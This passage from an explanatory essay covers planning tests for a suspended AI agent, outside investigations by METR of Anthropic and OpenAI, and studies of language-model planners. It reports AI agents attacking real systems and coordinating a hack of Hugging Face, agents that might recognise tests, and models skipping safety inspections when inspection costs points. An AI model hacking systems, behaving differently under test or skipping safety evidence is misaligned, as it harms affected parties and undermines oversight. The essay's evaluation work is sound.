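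A plan fixed in advance can still be bad, as a plan of 29 short sessions would be. The developer may also have run the tests privately and adjusted the agent until it passed. To prevent this, the plan can specify how to draw the tasks but delay the draw until the developer has handed over the final version of the agent.

Testers can't plan for every kind of failure. If a test reveals an unexpected one, they should investigate it with extra tests and report those separately from the planned tests.

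Letting people who disagree share the choice may help. The company could let the developer choose 14 of the 29 tests and the sceptical security officer choose the other 15. Even if the developer's 14 are worthless, the officer's 15 long sessions have a 79% chance of exposing a failed repair. If all 15 are clean, the company will be confident enough to restore permission.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

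Anthropic had a similar conflict of interest when it investigated its own models' attacks on real systems, since it chose which transcripts to search and which moments to replay. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR is allowed to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who can share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

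An extension requires both sides to agree, so METR has no right to one. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, which is reassuring but weaker than a contractual right.

METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December. Its other publications about Anthropic show that the terms of access can vary widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

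Newer terms are more generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

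Anthropic soon used that kind of power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate which of them depended on redacted evidence.

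### What an outsider adds

An outsider can disagree with the developer in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An outsider's clean result can also be stronger evidence than the developer's. Suppose a developer's own review would miss or explain away a serious fault 80% of the time, and an outsider's would do so 30% of the time. If neither review raises false alarms, a finding of "no serious fault" has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 from the developer and 3.3 from the outsider. The difference shrinks if the developer decides what the outsider may look at.

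Even preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes, as it did when Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR.

METR published a framework for outside investigations on 28 July. Under the framework, as The Decoder describes it, investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address its causes. They would need to interview staff, see complete transcripts or environments, and run every model involved. Running the models seems especially important because Anthropic's best evidence about Mythos 5 came from replays, which nobody can repeat or vary without the model. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

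METR's investigation of OpenAI was much smaller. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face over several days. According to METR's summary, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were out of scope. Such an investigation can establish what happened that week, but it is weak evidence about how often OpenAI's agents behave this way.

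OpenAI signed new agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Apollo Research, another of the four, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

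Outside access also doesn't settle which tests are right. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims an auditor could check. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Both points seem right, so it is important that outsiders say which conclusions readers can't check for themselves.

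### An AI planner that repeats itself

The company could instead ask an AI system to plan the tests, since it has no bonus that depends on the result. But an AI planner can also make poor choices. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested five language models in a simulated series of laboratory assays, asking each to find the best of 160,000 candidates. A model had 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and could use each one on a new candidate or one it had already tried. Readings were noisy, with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value, and about 15% of valid measurement orders failed. At the end, the model nominated one candidate and was scored on that candidate's true value.

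On an artificial set of candidates, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 94% of its measurements for re-tests, DeepSeek V3.1 used 91%, Opus 4.7 used 75%, GPT-6.1 Sol used 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. Two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38%. All five models ended with a worse candidate than either script, though the differences were small. The models' picks scored between 7.62 and 7.76, the scripts' picks scored 7.87 and 7.93, and the best possible candidate scored 8.76.

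Repetition lowered scores far more on data from a real protein, GB1. DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried 3.9. Their picks scored 0.84 and 1.12, while the simplest script scored 6.09.

Karim and Keon registered their design in advance, but they chose that script's number of re-tests after the runs, using whichever number worked best. The models were not tuned this way, so the comparison somewhat favors the script, though this can hardly explain a gap as large as the one on GB1. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 are also old models, and the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.36 on the same data.

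The three repetitive models seem to have re-tested candidates because they failed to generate new ones. Giving them an organized summary of their readings, or a note on how the candidates' values were structured, changed their share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced that share in all three, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between the two weakest models and the script. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem of relying on single readings. Re-testing its leading candidates in the last round recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by picking the wrong one.

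An AI planner could easily repeat itself whether it is looking for the best protein or for a fault, although the two searches are different. Suppose, as before, that only 2% of deletion tasks can trigger the office agent's fault. If 94% of a planner's 60 tests are repeats, it will try about four different tasks, with an 8% chance that at least one can trigger the fault. With 60 different tasks, the chance would be 70%. The company should give an AI planner a list of conditions that nobody has tested, and count how many different tasks its plan contains.

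### An AI planner that doesn't look

A planner may also decide that evidence isn't worth gathering. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gave four models a choice between inspecting safety evidence and deploying a system immediately. The experiment combined five fields of work, three probabilities of a problem, four levels of severity, five inspection costs and three ways of presenting the evidence into 900 settings, and ran each model five times in every setting. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

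When the prompt offered a safety report directly, Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. Severity had a strong effect, raising o3's rate from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for severe ones. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% changed no model's rate by more than 21 percentage points.

The probability of a problem should often matter more than that. If a problem always causes a failure and inspection always finds it, inspecting is worth 150 points times the probability of a problem. That is 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%, so if inspecting uses up 30 points, a model should skip it at 10% and do it at 70%. Nearly all of the models' explanations were about expected value, but their choices did not follow the calculation closely.

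Charging points for inspection had a much larger effect. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when it was free and nothing else was at stake. Charging 60 points cut the inspection rate to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. Adding a duty to fix whatever the inspection found raised the rate to about 50% for GPT-5.5 and over 90% for Opus 4.8, but made little difference for Sonnet 4.6 and o3.

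The models halted in 88% to 100% of cases where a finding required it. This suggests a company should worry more about an AI planner skipping a test than ignoring a bad result. The company should set the testing budget itself and make essential tests compulsory. It should also calculate the value of each plan separately, and change the stated probabilities to see whether the planner's recommendations change sensibly. The planner's explanation is a poor substitute for this check, because the models often cited probability even when it had little effect on their choice.

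### A checklist for judging a plan

Someone other than its author should check the plan before testing starts. Most of the faults below can be corrected, but if a plan would restore permission whatever the results, the checker should return it to its author immediately, because its tests can't affect the decision.

| Question | Visible sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| What claim are the tests meant to support? | The plan gives no failure limit, conditions or confidence, or doesn't name the agent's version |
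| Could the tests expose a failed repair? | Nobody has run the suspended version through them |
| Where do the tests go? | They follow traffic, so only 5 in 1,000 involve deletions |
| How varied are they? | A few tasks account for most of the runs |
| What could the results change? | No result would keep the agent suspended |
| Who chose the tasks, and when? | The developer saw them before handing over the final version |
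| Will the report include every run? | The plan has no rule for discarding runs, or the logs show more runs than the report |
| How much does old evidence count? | Tests from before the repair count in full |
| Might the agent recognise the tests? | The plan doesn't estimate the chance that the sandbox hides a fault |
| What harm could the tests do? | The plan has no estimate of harm, or reuses one made for an earlier model |
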